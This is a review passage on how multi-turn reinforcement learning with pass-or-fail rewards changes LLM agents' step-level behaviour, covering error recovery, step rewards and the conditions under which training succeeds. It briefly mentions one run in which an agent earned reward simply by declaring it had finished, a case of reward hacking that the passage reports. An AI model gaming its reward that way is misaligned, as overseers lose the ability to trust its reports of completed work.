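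Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured how individual steps change under a terminal reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two tasks in which a program can score each step. The first is a programming task with several attempts, scored by the share of tests that the current code passes. The second is FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, where a program can calculate the value of every move. During training on the programming task, the final reward rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097.

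They then gave the trained and untrained models the same situations and compared their next actions:

| Situations | Trained model better, programming | Trained model better, FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from ordinary rollouts | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Just after a deliberate error | 67.3% | 65.7% |

The trained agent had mainly become better at recovering from errors, which is sensible to learn when a rollout allows many steps and mistakes aren't penalized. With fewer steps allowed, its advantage over the untrained model shrank, and on some tasks the untrained model did better. An agent like this is also a poor choice when an action, such as a payment, can't be undone.

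Step rewards helped when they were accurate. On FrozenLake, agents trained on the exact value of each move and agents trained with GiGPO both kept more of their success under tight step limits. On the Berkeley function-calling tasks, where exact values aren't available, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also had some success with varying the number of steps allowed during training, which needs no step rewards.

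### What the successful cases have in common

Nearly all the agents that learned well from pass-or-fail reward alone already succeeded at a noticeable rate before reinforcement learning, either because of SFT or because the model was already capable. Even the agent in *Planner-R1*, which started with a success rate of only 0.6%, probably had some early successes to learn from. This condition has the best evidence, because small models learned travel planning after SFT when rewarded only for full passes, while a small model without SFT did not.

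The final checks were also hard to satisfy without doing the work. An agent has to use the company's tools to bring its database into the correct state, and it is very unlikely to meet every constraint on an itinerary by accident. The exception is the run in which the agent could earn reward by declaring that it had finished. The tasks took tens of steps rather than hundreds, and they ran in simulators where mistakes did no damage and detours only used computing time. No experiment has varied these other conditions one at a time, so some of them may not matter.

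Agents that met these conditions did not always improve. Terminal-only PPO raised the success rate of Wang, Leong and colleagues' fine-tuned agent by less than one percentage point, and a pass-or-fail reward seemed to make the agent slightly worse in Zhou, Jiang and colleagues' single-update test. Researchers also rarely publish runs in which an agent learned nothing, so the published cases probably make terminal-only training look more reliable than it is.
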